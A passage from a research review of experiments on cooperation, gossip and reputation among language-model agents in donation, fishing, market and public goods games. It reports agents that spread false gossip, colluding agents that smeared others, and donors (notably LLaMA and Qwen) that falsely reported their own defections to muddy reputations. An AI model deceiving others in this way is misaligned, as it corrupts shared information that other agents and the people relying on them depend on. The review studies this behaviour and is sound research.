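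*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) describes indirect reciprocity as an alternative way to implement metanorms, because agents can punish without sacrificing short-term payoffs. Agents in Horiguchi's game could not punish this way, by withholding help, because they had no way to help one another.

### Agreeing on a norm without knowing the payoffs

The two previous experiments told agents exactly what each action would earn. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) withheld that information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. Their agents fished in a shared lake whose fish stock grew back at a limited rate. The agents chose how much effort to put into fishing, but had to learn from experience how their effort affected their catch and the remaining stock.

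In each round, agents could give up some of their own resources to punish another agent, see how well some of the other agents were doing, and propose a short written norm for the group. They then voted on the proposals, and the winning norm appeared in everyone's next prompt. Each agent began with a belief such as "Preserve the lake for future generations" or "Maximize your catch while the fish are abundant". A run ended when the fish stock collapsed, when any agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

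The experiment used seven models. When fish grew back quickly, groups running on DeepSeek-R1 often lasted nearly all 50 rounds, while groups running on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30. When fish grew back slowly, groups of larger models survived longer if they started with altruistic beliefs, but groups of smaller models collapsed early either way.

However, groups needed more than restraint to survive for long. Some altruistic groups of smaller models starved because they caught too little, even though there was plenty of fish. DeepSeek-R1 did better partly because it cautiously raised its target after the stock had stabilised, whereas GPT-4o hardly changed its target.

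Gupta and colleagues then removed the vote, the information about other agents' success, or both. Without either, groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average. Learning from successful agents raised this only to 17.6, whereas voting alone raised it to about 27, and to 38 in groups that started selfish. Overfishing pays off for a few rounds, so agents who copy successful agents may copy the behaviour that ruins the lake. A vote gives the group a shared standard before that happens. GPT-4o groups benefited much less from voting alone, lasting 16.7 rounds.

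The result supports the theoretical argument that agents need to agree on what counts as good conduct. But the agents agreed on a rule for fishing, not on one another's reputations, and a group can follow such a rule without rewarding anyone for their record. Gupta and colleagues also did not test the effect of punishment among language models. They removed it only from simulations with simple programmed agents, where cooperation then declined quickly.

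### Whether free riders can take over

An evolved norm is more convincing if it survives the arrival of agents that do not follow it. Horibe and Toyokawa (2025) examined one part of this robustness in *Strategy Evolution in Repeated Donation Games among Large Language Model* by measuring how similar the written strategies in a donation game were. Claude's strategies converged on cooperation and became less diverse over generations, while Gemini's stayed varied.

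Convergence makes cooperation safer if the agents all discriminate, but more fragile if they all become unconditionally generous. The similarity of their texts does not show which has happened.

The tenth-generation Claude strategy described earlier suggests a third possibility. If everyone else followed it and gave 89%, a newcomer that never gave anything would finish with about 6,700 units, compared with an average of about 11,900 for the others, and would not survive. But donors treat a recipient who gave 64% just as well as one who gave 89%, so a newcomer that always gave 64% would finish with about 14,600 units and pass its strategy on. The rule therefore protects well against open defection but poorly against agents that give somewhat less than everyone else. If new agents kept copying such a newcomer, donations would fall until donors began to notice the difference.

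*Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) reports an experiment with a newcomer, though in a different game. Four GPT-4o agents shared a natural resource for three simulated months, to give them time to establish a sustainable way of using it. A fifth agent then joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare. The share of runs in which the resource survived fell from 53% to 33%, and the average survival time fell from 9.3 to 6.6 months. The average gain per agent nearly halved. The original agents gradually persuaded the newcomer to behave more sustainably, but often too late.

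Some older models did not resist free riding. In a public goods game in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?* (2024), one player never contributed, and the GPT-3.5 agents responded by contributing more. This made up for the shortfall and left the free rider better off. A study that measured only contributions would have recorded an increase in cooperation.

### What newer models add

No one seems to have published a repeat of Vallinder and Hughes's experiment with the leading models of 2026. Tewolde and colleagues include an evolutionary analysis of recent models in *CoopEval*, but they did not have agents write strategies and hand them down. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) covers Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other recent models, but it uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma and so concerns direct reciprocity.

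The closest evidence comes from *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), which tested small, cheap versions of recent models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini). The study simulated users who see how well others' agents are doing and copy the successful ones, in three group games: a public goods game, a shared resource game, and a game in which the group must work together to avert a risk. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over in all three games and everyone ended up worse off. In groups of four, competition between groups partly restored cooperation in the first two games.

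Given these results, it is unsafe to assume that cooperation will grow whenever people replace poorly performing agents with better ones. The results do not contradict the Claude result, because a contribution in a group game also benefits those who contributed nothing, whereas a donor in the donation game can give less to a particular defector. We don't yet know whether newer models would use that option better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did.

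### The objection that prompts supply the stakes

Anagnou and Salge question what experiments like these can reveal about language models. Vallinder and Hughes told agents to maximise their units and let the richest survive. Anagnou and Salge argue that the experimenters thus supplied the agents' "stake", meaning whatever they act as if they care about, and that the outcome follows largely from the payoffs. They also argue that models are likely to recognise well-known games from their training data, so a model could cooperate because it has read about such games rather than because it has worked out how others will react.

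Critics of these experiments accept that they show language models can sustain norms. But they object that the experiments don't show which norms models would form from stakes of their own, rather than from payoffs they were assigned. Many experiments with people also specify the payoffs, but researchers already know a great deal about what people care about outside the laboratory.

Payoffs alone cannot explain Vallinder and Hughes's results. All three models had the same goal and faced the same payoffs, yet Claude's donations rose while GPT-4o's fell, and donations also ended at different levels across Claude populations. This is the problem of equilibrium selection. Something else, such as the model's own tendencies or chance differences in the first strategies, must have determined which equilibrium each population reached.

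Claude's cooperation plausibly counts as a norm under Anagnou and Salge's three criteria. They require that behaviour becomes more uniform, which Horibe and Toyokawa found; that similar communities can settle on different behaviour, which Vallinder and Hughes's five runs support; and that behaviour depends on how agents respond to each other, for which the shorter trace is partial evidence. A full test of this last criterion would remove the trace altogether, so that donors could no longer reward or penalise anyone's record.

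The worry that models recognise a game from their training data is harder to dismiss. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that a game may be more common in one model's training data than in another's, which could explain some of the differences they found. Changing the game's name does not rule this out. Anagnou and Salge discuss a simulation of the El Farol Bar, a classic problem in which people want to visit a bar only if it is not too crowded. Shortening the name to "Bar" did not change the agents' behaviour, but they could still have recognised the problem's structure. A better check would present the same payoffs in several unrelated settings, as Chen did when a change of wording removed gpt-4.1-mini's favouritism.

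Gupta and colleagues partly met the objection by withholding the payoffs, but they gave their agents altruistic or selfish beliefs at the start, and overfishing is a textbook dilemma. Pilgrim and colleagues went further, using agents that did not know how the market paid them, received no feedback and had no memory. Selection still changed the agents' behaviour, because the prompts of successful agents spread. In a second market, which charged agents for the length of their answers, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, although no rule penalised or rewarded accuracy.

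The same method would work for the donation game. An experimenter could leave out the instruction to maximise units, describe the exchange as an ordinary task, and still copy the prompts of the agents that end up richest. If donors came to favour recipients with good records more than in a control where survivors were chosen at random, an instruction to pursue wealth could not be the explanation.

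The two kinds of stake are less distinct for agents in practical use, because their users also give them goals. Anagnou and Salge give the example of an agent that buys supplies for a firm. It is told to get a good deal, but it may also try to help the supplier's agent, and nobody has told it how to weigh the two goals. They propose comparing such loosely worded tasks with versions that state exact payoffs, and comparing models before and after the training that makes them helpful to users. The second comparison could show whether that training produced Claude's early generosity, on which its later cooperation may have depended.

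## Experiments that give or withhold information about reputation

Vallinder and Hughes always showed donors at least one of the recipient's past acts, so their experiment can't show what donors would have done without a record. Zhu and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison because they ran the same donation game with and without a channel for agents to tell each other how others had behaved.

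### How the gossip system works

The system, called ALIGN, gives agents three roles. The donor is the actor, and the recipient is the witness, because nobody else sees what the donor did. All the other agents are the audience. Each encounter has five steps:

1. The donor learns the recipient's name and how many units each of them holds. Its prompt also contains its memory of its own encounters and a log of every message published so far.
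2. The donor cooperates or defects and briefly justifies its choice.
3. The recipient chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a short public message about the donor in that tone.
4. The program adds the message to the log, which every agent can read.
5. Both agents write a reflection on how to earn more, and the program stores it in their memories.

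Sending a message did not reduce an agent's payoff, and no rule required messages to be true. In the control condition, agents played the same game and remembered their own encounters but published nothing.

A donor who helped gave up 1 unit, and the recipient gained 5. Each population had nine agents running on the same model, and no two agents met twice. Zhu and colleagues ran every condition five times. The table shows how often donors helped. DeepSeek-V3.1 appears twice because it can either reason at length before answering or answer directly. For the first two columns, the researchers told the agents in the prompt that the game would continue indefinitely, with a discount factor γ of 0.99.

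| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0% | 62% | 50% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 54% | 1% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, direct | 0% | 94% | 0% | 90% | 27% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 2% | 97% | 1% |
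| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 65% | 52% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% | 4% |

Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped anyone. With it, cooperation ranged from 60% to 100%.

The intermediate averages may be misleading. Qwen's 69% has a standard error of 24 percentage points, close to the largest possible for five runs, but agents in the same run earned almost equal amounts. Most likely, nearly everyone cooperated in some runs and nearly everyone defected in others. That would fit the theory, in which universal defection remains an equilibrium even with public gossip.

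The control still contained some information about past conduct, because a donor could have worked out from its recipient's holdings how often the recipient had given. Everyone started with the same number of units, every gift received added 5 and every gift made subtracted 1. If agents started with 10, a recipient holding 13 must have received one gift and made two. The information probably made little difference, because with six of the eight models, no agent gave anything.

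### An endless game of eight encounters

Zhu and colleagues stopped the "endless" game after 36 rounds, but each agent played in far fewer. Nine agents form 36 different pairs, so if every pair meets once, each agent has eight encounters, four as donor and four as recipient.

The reported payoffs confirm that each agent had eight encounters, not 36. When everyone cooperated, the average discounted return was 15.44. Over eight encounters, an agent would earn 15.33 if it started as a donor and 15.57 if it started as a recipient. Five agents that start as donors and four that start as recipients would therefore average 15.44. With 36 encounters each, agents would have earned about 61.

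The results therefore describe how agents begin a game they believe to be endless. Eight encounters are enough to show that gossip can start cooperation, but leave little time for mistaken reputations to accumulate. In the simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, a single disagreement could take well over a hundred interactions to resolve.

### Telling agents when the game ends

In another condition, agents could still gossip but knew that the game would last exactly 36 rounds. A purely selfish agent should then refuse to cooperate from the start. Five models never cooperated and o4-mini almost never did, but GPT-4o Mini cooperated almost as much as before.

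This is strong evidence that most of the models did not help out of habit or kindness, because agents had the same means of learning about each other in both conditions, and the game had a known end in only one. But the prompts in the main runs also included a hint about game theory. In the game with a known end, the hint was to reason backwards from the last round, which leads to defection. In the endless game, it was to check whether changing a single action would increase the agent's payoff. Zhu and colleagues repeated only the endless game without the hint, so it is unclear how many models would have worked out for themselves that they should defect in the game with a known end.

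Removing the hint from the endless game had little effect on the models that had cooperated most consistently, except LLaMA, whose cooperation fell from 94% to 58%. Gemini rose from 60% to 91%, and Kimi fell from 73% to 46%. Removing the written reflections rather than the hint left six models at 97% or more but reduced Kimi and Qwen to zero. Small changes to the prompt can affect some models as much as the reputation system does.

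The discount factor, γ, provides a finer test. With these payoffs, a good reputation can be worth what a donor gives up for it only when γ is at least 0.2. Agents should therefore defect at 0.1, while cooperation is possible at 0.5 and 0.99. DeepSeek with reasoning and o4-mini followed this pattern closely. At γ = 0.5, one DeepSeek agent calculated that cooperating was worth about 2 units, which matches the formula for a donor who expects cooperation to continue. GPT-4o Mini always cooperated, whatever the discount factor, and LLaMA cooperated more at 0.1 than at 0.5, the reverse of what its incentives implied.

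### Signals and their meaning

Messages in ordinary language contain a judgment as well as a report. One DeepSeek agent wrote that a donor's repeated defection undermined trust and deserved harsh criticism. To test whether such language was necessary, Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. In one version, all agents knew that 1 meant approval and 0 meant a warning. In the other, nobody told them what the digits meant.

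A further experiment kept the written gossip but let donors publish a report of their own action too, which could be false.

| Model | Written gossip | Digits, agreed meaning | Digits, no agreed meaning | Gossip plus donors' reports |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o Mini | 99% | 100% | 99% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 47% | 26% | 71% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 81% | 10% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, direct | 94% | 100% | 87% | 73% |
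| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 99% | 20% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 56% | 3% | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 36% | 19% | 0% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that binary signals cannot fully replace written gossip, because four models cooperated less with digits than with gossip, even when they agreed on what the digits meant. But the results for these four models varied so much between runs that none of the differences is clear. The other four models cooperated at least as much with digits.

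An agreed meaning has a much larger effect. For o4-mini, knowing what the digits meant raised cooperation from 20% to 99%. In one encounter without an agreed meaning, an o4-mini donor refused because it saw no guarantee that anyone would interpret the signals. The recipient, running on the same model, then published a 0 to mark the refusal. Both agents might have read a 0 the same way, but the donor could not count on that. Anastassacos and colleagues found the same coordination problem among learning agents, which had to discover which label meant "good". Ordinary words such as "generous" and "exploit" largely solve it, because language models have already learned what these words mean.

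The digits also help to rule out the possibility that gossip succeeded merely because donors were warned about it. Prompts in the gossip condition told donors that a permanent message about them might affect how others treated them later, which could have improved their behavior whatever the messages said. When recipients published a digit with no agreed meaning about every donor, five models cooperated in only 3% to 26% of encounters, so knowing that a public signal would follow was not enough to make these models cooperate consistently.

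### False gossip and false reports

When everyone helps, the main comparison cannot show whether donors use gossip to tell good recipients from bad ones. Zhu and colleagues also added a persistent defector to some games. It received less help as reports of its conduct accumulated, which is better evidence that donors use gossip this way.

They also added two colluding agents that always defected, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more on average than the colluders. This is better evidence of indirect reciprocity than a high rate of cooperation, because it shows that defectors gained less than those who helped. The ordinary agents seem to have managed this partly by comparing the gossip with their own experience.

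Ordinary agents sometimes published falsehoods as well. One Gemini agent congratulated a donor on cooperating just after that donor had refused to help it. A Qwen agent received help, then accused the donor of defecting and advised everyone not to cooperate with that donor. If believed, the false accusation does more harm than the false praise, because other agents may punish a cooperator and then disagree about whether their refusals were justified.

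The models behaved differently when donors could report on their own actions. DeepSeek with reasoning always cooperated and always reported truthfully. LLaMA cooperated in 15% of encounters and reported its action truthfully in 15%, which suggests that it almost always reported its defections as cooperation. Qwen never cooperated, and 64% of its reports were false.

One Qwen donor explained that it expected the recipient to report the defection truthfully but thought the two conflicting accounts would leave later donors unsure whom to believe. If enough donors are unsure, a bad reputation no longer does an agent much harm, so the idea was not foolish. It was still a poor strategy for the group, because when every agent followed it, nobody received anything.

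Zhu and colleagues present this experiment as evidence that their system is robust, since five models still cooperated at least 71% of the time. But the results also show that an extra source of information can seriously damage cooperation. LLaMA, Kimi and Qwen had all cooperated in more than two thirds of encounters when only recipients could write messages.

### Gossip in a market

Zhu and colleagues also tried the system in other games, including a market with six sellers and six buyers. Sellers could make a good product at a cost of 1 or a poor one at no cost. Buyers chose a seller and bought either a standard product for 1 or a customised one for 3. The customised product was the better purchase only if its quality was high. After each round, buyers could publish reviews.

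Reviews raised the share of good products made by DeepSeek with reasoning from 11% to 99%, and buyers chose the customised version 95% of the time, up from 8%. Reviews hardly changed quality for o4-mini, because its sellers already made good products 82% of the time without them. GPT-4o Mini's sellers rarely made good products with or without reviews.

Reviews plainly helped many of these markets, but buyers used sellers' reputations to get good products, much as the clients of cleaner fish use reputations to choose a partner who will serve them well. The buyers gave up nothing to reward honest sellers, so this is evidence that transparency works, and it is only indirectly relevant to indirect reciprocity.

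### Reputation compared with other arrangements

Gossip can produce near-universal cooperation in a favourable setting. Tewolde and colleagues tested reputation in a harder setting and compared it with repetition, mediation and contracts. Their benchmark, *CoopEval*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. The researchers instructed each agent to maximise its own points.

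The agents played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the trust game and the traveller's dilemma. In the trust game, one player decided whether to invest more money with another, who decided at the same time whether to share the returns. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each named a number from 2 to 5. If the numbers matched, both received that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number received that number plus 2, and the other player received the lower number minus 2. Each player therefore gains by naming a number just below the other's, until both name 2.

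In the reputation conditions, agents met randomly chosen partners and saw what had happened in those partners' last three rounds. One version showed only the partner's own encounters. The other added higher-order information about how the partner's earlier opponents had behaved, how those opponents' opponents had behaved, and so on within the three rounds. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another.

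Under repetition, agents kept the same partners. Under mediation and contracts, each agent proposed a mediator or contract, the group voted on the proposals, and the agents then played once.

The table shows average payoffs on a scale where 0% is what agents earn if everyone defects and 100% is what they earn if everyone cooperates.

| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust game | Public goods | Traveller's dilemma | Average |
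|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 10% | 9% | 3% | 6% | 7% |
| Reputation, higher-order | 36% | 43% | 10% | 2% | 23% |
| Reputation, own encounters only | 41% | 67% | 17% | 4% | 32% |
| Repetition | 77% | 89% | 33% | 36% | 59% |
| Mediation | 83% | 81% | 47% | 67% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 78% | 88% | 71% | 80% |

Reputation clearly helped in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, helped much less in the public goods game, and did not help in the traveller's dilemma. Overall, it recovered far less of the possible gain than the other arrangements, although all of them can support full cooperation in theory.

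Tewolde and colleagues then simulated selection by starting with equal shares of the six models and repeatedly increasing the share of those that earned more, as might happen if users switched to more successful agents. Without any arrangement, the average payoff fell from 7% to 2%. Under repetition it rose from 59% to 99%, and under mediation and contracts it reached practically 100%.

They did not run this simulation for reputation. The simulation requires a table of what each model earns against each other model, but under reputation an agent's payoff depends on the records of everyone it might meet. It is therefore unknown whether selection would have rescued reputation as it rescued repetition.

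In the public goods game with first-order reputation, Qwen earned 1.22 points on average. The two Gemini models averaged 1.01, barely more than the 1 point that everyone gets when nobody contributes. Models generally tended to free-ride in the first round, but the Gemini models did not. If cooperative models earn the least, selection would initially reduce their numbers.

### Why reputation did worse

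In the first round, when no agent had a record, most models free-rode in the public goods game or undercut their partner in the traveller's dilemma at least half of the time. These choices gave them bad records. Across the games, agents defected 80% to 100% of the time against a partner who had defected in the previous round. This response is necessary for indirect reciprocity, but it can also prevent cooperation from ever developing in a population that starts with many defectors.

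Agents cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Timing may explain part of this difference. Partners lack a history only in round one, before agents have met any defectors, so the comparison also reflects a general loss of confidence after that round.

The incentives to cooperate were also weaker than in the gossip experiment. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. If partners react only to the previous round, an agent gains by cooperating when partners are more likely to cooperate with an agent with a good record than with one with a bad record by over 1/(0.8 × 2), or about 63 percentage points. With Zhu and colleagues' payoffs and discount factor, about 20 percentage points is enough. Showing three rounds lowers CoopEval's threshold, but only if agents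 also respond to the older actions.

Reputation is harder to use in group games because an agent cannot refuse one player without refusing the others. If one of two partners has a bad record, withholding a contribution punishes the other partner equally. Contracts avoid this problem because each player's payment depends only on its own action. That may be why they produced 88% of the possible gain in the public goods game, compared with 17% for the better version of reputation.

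Contracts and mediators also require less guessing about what others will do. Once a good contract is in force, an agent can see from the payoffs that cooperating is best. In the public goods game, 94% of the proposed contracts made cooperation at least as good as defection whatever the others did. One good proposal could serve the whole group, whereas a reputation system works only if many agents separately choose to use the records. Tewolde and colleagues used GPT-5.2, one of the six models they tested, to classify the agents' reasoning. By its classification, agents were uncertain about other players' intentions in 58% of decisions under reputation, more than under any other arrangement.

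These results do not mean that platforms should always prefer contracts, because CoopEval enforced contracts perfectly and at no cost, while its reputation records covered only three rounds and contained no judgments. The experiment also didn't completely isolate indirect reciprocity. In one sample prompt, an agent meets the same partner in two successive rounds, so it could repay that partner directly. Cooperation under reputation was low even with this opportunity for direct reciprocity.

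### Letting agents choose their partners

Agents in both of these studies had to play with whoever the program assigned, except for the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' market. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) let agents avoid partners they distrusted. Their reputation system is called RepuNet.

After an encounter, each agent writes an opinion of its partner in ordinary language, for example that James puts his own interests before the community's, and gives the partner a score from −1 to 1. It also writes how it thinks others see it. Each opinion applies to one role, because a reliable investor might not be a reliable borrower. If the agent has a strong opinion of how its partner behaved, it can gossip to a third agent, which then revises its own opinion of the partner.

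Opinions then affect who meets whom. Links between agents show whom each is willing to deal with. An agent can create, keep or cut its link to a partner after meeting them, and can cut an existing link after hearing gossip. A defector may therefore lose opportunities to play as well as help from the agents it meets.

Ren and colleagues tested RepuNet in three scenarios: the prisoner's dilemma, a choice of whether to join a voluntary resource-sharing scheme, and a trust-based investment game. In all three, cooperation survived with RepuNet but collapsed without it. Agents with good reputations formed dense, lasting clusters and cut off those who exploited others. Removing any one part of RepuNet reduced cooperation, sometimes to the point of collapse.

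The agents preferred to share positive gossip, whereas people tend to prefer negative gossip. In Zhu and colleagues' study, chat models similarly usually praised helpers but described defections in neutral terms, though reasoning models criticised more readily. An agent that hears only praise can still avoid defectors by treating a lack of praise as a bad sign, but it cannot tell a defector from a newcomer.

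Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet relies on some agents being altruists from the start. This matters because a minority of committed cooperators can solve the hardest part of the problem, as they did for Anastassacos and colleagues' learning agents. RepuNet's agents also have written personalities, which influence what satisfies them and when they gossip. RepuNet may therefore preserve and spread cooperation that these descriptions introduced, which is useful but doesn't show that selfish agents create it.

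The experiment also combines several possible causes of cooperation. Partners can meet repeatedly, so an agent may cooperate to keep a valuable relationship, which is direct reciprocity. Agents can also protect themselves, without any sacrifice, by cutting links to defectors. RepuNet is good evidence that reputation and partner choice together can prevent collapse, but it cannot show how much of the effect comes from indirect reciprocity. Researchers could measure this by keeping the opinions and gossip but assigning partners at random, with no pair meeting twice.

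### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Several earlier studies found that models trained to reason at length cooperate less than ordinary chat models. Zhu and colleagues argue that this depends on the incentives. Their reasoning models almost never cooperated when there was no gossip or when the last round was known, but they often cooperated more than chat models when a reputation could bring future help. On this view, earlier studies mostly observed reasoning models in situations where selfish agents had nothing to gain by helping.

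CoopEval supports the first half of this argument. In games played once, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash nearly always defected. So did Qwen3-30B and the version of Gemini without reasoning, which suggests that the difference in cooperation is no longer mainly between reasoning and chat models. The exception was the older GPT-4o, which cooperated about half of the time in most games. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text produced by reasoning models.

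The gossip experiment also doesn't separate reasoning from non-reasoning models as cleanly as the argument implies. Zhu and colleagues class Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct as reasoning models, but Tewolde and colleagues count a smaller Instruct model from the same Qwen3 family as non-reasoning. Kimi's behavior was not carefully strategic either, since it cooperated 52% of the time at γ = 0.1, when helping could not leave it better off.

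The two modes of DeepSeek-V3.1 make a better comparison because they use the same underlying model. They behaved almost identically without gossip, with gossip and with a known last round. They differed clearly only at γ = 0.1, where the direct mode cooperated 27% of the time and the reasoning mode never did. Both modes had to write a short justification before choosing, so even the direct one did some reasoning. The evidence suggests that more reasoning helps a model notice when a reputation brings too little benefit to justify cooperating, but it does not show that reasoning makes agents more cooperative when the benefit could be large enough.

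Capable models may not cooperate even when cooperation could benefit them. In CoopEval, most models did poorly although reputation could have supported cooperation. A selfish agent has to estimate whether others will reward a good record. If it expects them to defect anyway, defecting is the sensible choice, and careful reasoning will only make it defect more consistently. In the gossip experiment, for example, o4-mini cooperated 99% of the time when the signals had an agreed meaning and 20% of the time when it could not be sure that anyone would understand them.

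### When more information reduces cooperation

In CoopEval, higher-order information lowered average payoffs from 32% to 23%. In theory it should help, because agents need it to tell a justified refusal to cooperate from an unjustified one. The fall was clear in the trust and public goods games but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In that game, agents earned more with higher-order information in two of the five combinations of record length and continuation probability that Tewolde and colleagues tried.

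The format of the prompts was probably part of the problem. One sample prompt contains 14 lines of nested histories that describe only six different encounters, and the same match between agents 9 and 10 appears four times. To decide whether a past refusal was justified, an agent would have to find the right branch, work out what the refused player had done earlier and ignore the repetitions. Claude and Gemini populations benefited from the simpler chain of acts that Vallinder and Hughes gave them, so higher-order information is not harmful in itself.

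Longer records did not help either. In the prisoner's dilemma with first-order reputation, agents reached 49% of the possible gain when they saw two past rounds, 41% when they saw three and 42% when they saw four. With higher-order information, the figures were 54%, 36% and 41%. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models handle long histories poorly, and cite a 2026 paper by Liu and colleagues, *The memory curse*, whose subtitle contains the claim that expanded recall "erodes cooperative intent". But in Tewolde and colleagues' data, most of the decline occurs between two rounds and three, and each figure comes from only three repetitions.

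Tewolde and colleagues also report that first-order reputation worked better when the game was less likely to continue, the opposite of what theory predicts. Agents reached 54% of the possible gain when the chance of another round was 70%, and 32% when it was 90%. The scoring method may explain some of this difference. Every game ran for a fixed number of rounds, and they gave later rounds less weight according to the chance that the game would have reached them. Over 15 rounds, the first round counts for about 30% of the result at a continuation probability of 70% and about 13% at 90%. If cooperation declines as bad records accumulate, the 70% condition will score higher even if agents behave the same way in both. Comparing cooperation round by round would show whether the agents responded to the continuation probability.

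Whether agents can turn information into a judgment that others share therefore matters more than how much they can see. Written gossip from recipients and digits with an agreed meaning both conveyed such judgments briefly. With nested histories, each agent had to judge for itself, and donors' reports about themselves added claims that others had reason to doubt. To keep information manageable in larger populations, Zhu and colleagues propose storing all gossip outside the prompt and retrieving only messages about the current partner.

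Retrieval would shorten the prompt but could remove the context that makes a refusal look justified. If Carol refused Bob because he had defected, a donor who retrieves only the messages about Carol may see the refusal but not Bob's defection. A stored label for Carol that accounted for Bob's reputation would avoid this. The digits were close to such a label, but the recipient assigned them, and a defector who has just been refused has little reason to record that the refusal was fair. Tewolde and colleagues leave to future work reputation systems with built-in social norms, which could assign labels consistently.

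## Tests of how language models judge reputations

In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, agents cooperated most reliably when a public message conveyed a clear verdict on the donor. Whether such verdicts sustain cooperation depends on the rule used to reach them. Pires and colleagues measured the rules that 21 language models apply. Each model read about a donor who had helped or refused someone and had to call the donor "good" or "bad", without playing a game itself.

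### Turning answers into a norm

A typical prompt introduces two people, Wei and Mei, and states that the model previously thought Mei was bad. Mei asks Wei for money, and Wei refuses. The model then gives its opinion of Wei. The researchers combined five phrasings, 16 names from four world regions, nine contexts, two actions and two prior reputations to make 43,200 prompts.

The researchers split the prompts equally among the four situations that define a norm, and the share of "good" answers in each situation gave one of the norm's four probabilities. They set the models to give their most likely answer every time, so a probability of 0.7 means that a model answered "good" in about 70% of the cases for that situation, not that its answer to a single case varied.

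Pires and colleagues then calculated how much people would cooperate if they all adopted a model's verdicts. Each of the 100 players in their simulated population always helps, never helps, or helps only those with a good reputation. For each of the 5,151 ways to divide the players among these strategies, they calculated how often players of each type would have a good reputation and how much those players would earn. Players tend to copy those who earn more, and occasionally switch strategy at random. This determines how much time the population spends in each mixture. The level of cooperation under the model's verdicts is the average rate of helping over that time.

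### What the models approved of

Nearly all the models approved of helping a good recipient and disapproved of refusing one. They disagreed about bad recipients, as this selection shows.

| Model | Helps good | Refuses good | Helps bad | Refuses bad | Closest textbook norm |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.000 | 0.004 | 0.956 | 0.135 | Image scoring |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.000 | 0.145 | 0.996 | 0.621 | Simple standing |
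| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.000 | 0.032 | 1.000 | 0.311 | Image scoring |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.197 | 0.997 | 0.685 | Simple standing |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 0.838 | 0.684 | Simple standing |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.022 | 0.265 | 0.826 | Stern judging |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.000 | 0.025 | 0.620 | 0.699 | None |
| Grok 2 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.723 | 0.506 | None |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.000 | 0.849 | 1.000 | 0.835 | None |

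Most models fell between image scoring and simple standing, and newer and larger versions were usually closer to simple standing. Llama 2 7B approved of almost everything, so defectors kept their good reputations and cooperation failed. Llama 3.3 70B was the only model close to stern judging, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was close to image scoring. As mentioned earlier, the ranking of these two models' norms reverses when opinions become private.

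Approval varied with the details of the prompt. When the prompt described a concrete need and stated what the donor would give up by helping, the models were almost 40% less likely to approve of refusing a bad recipient than when it mentioned only unspecified help. Changing the gender or region suggested by the names shifted approval by up to nearly 10%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet often declined to judge, especially when the donor had refused to help. Its figures cover only the cases it judged.

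### GPT-4o compared with simple standing

GPT-4o's norm looks like simple standing with slightly less sharp distinctions. The table shows how this difference affects what a player can expect to earn from one turn as donor and the next as recipient if b = 5 and c = 1, everyone shares one opinion of each player, and the next donor helps only players of good reputation.

| Donor's choice | Simple standing | GPT-4o's norm |
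|---|---:|---:|
| Help a good recipient | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Refuse a good recipient | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Help a bad recipient | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Refuse a bad recipient | 5.0 | 3.4 |

Under simple standing, a donor who meets a known defector earns 1 more by refusing than by helping. Under GPT-4o's norm, refusing earns the donor about 0.6 less than helping, because almost a third of justified refusals lead to a bad reputation. Selfish donors should therefore help defectors. Image scoring has the same flaw, but it is milder under GPT-4o's norm. If fewer than about 64% of donors discriminate, a good reputation brings in less and refusing becomes worthwhile again.

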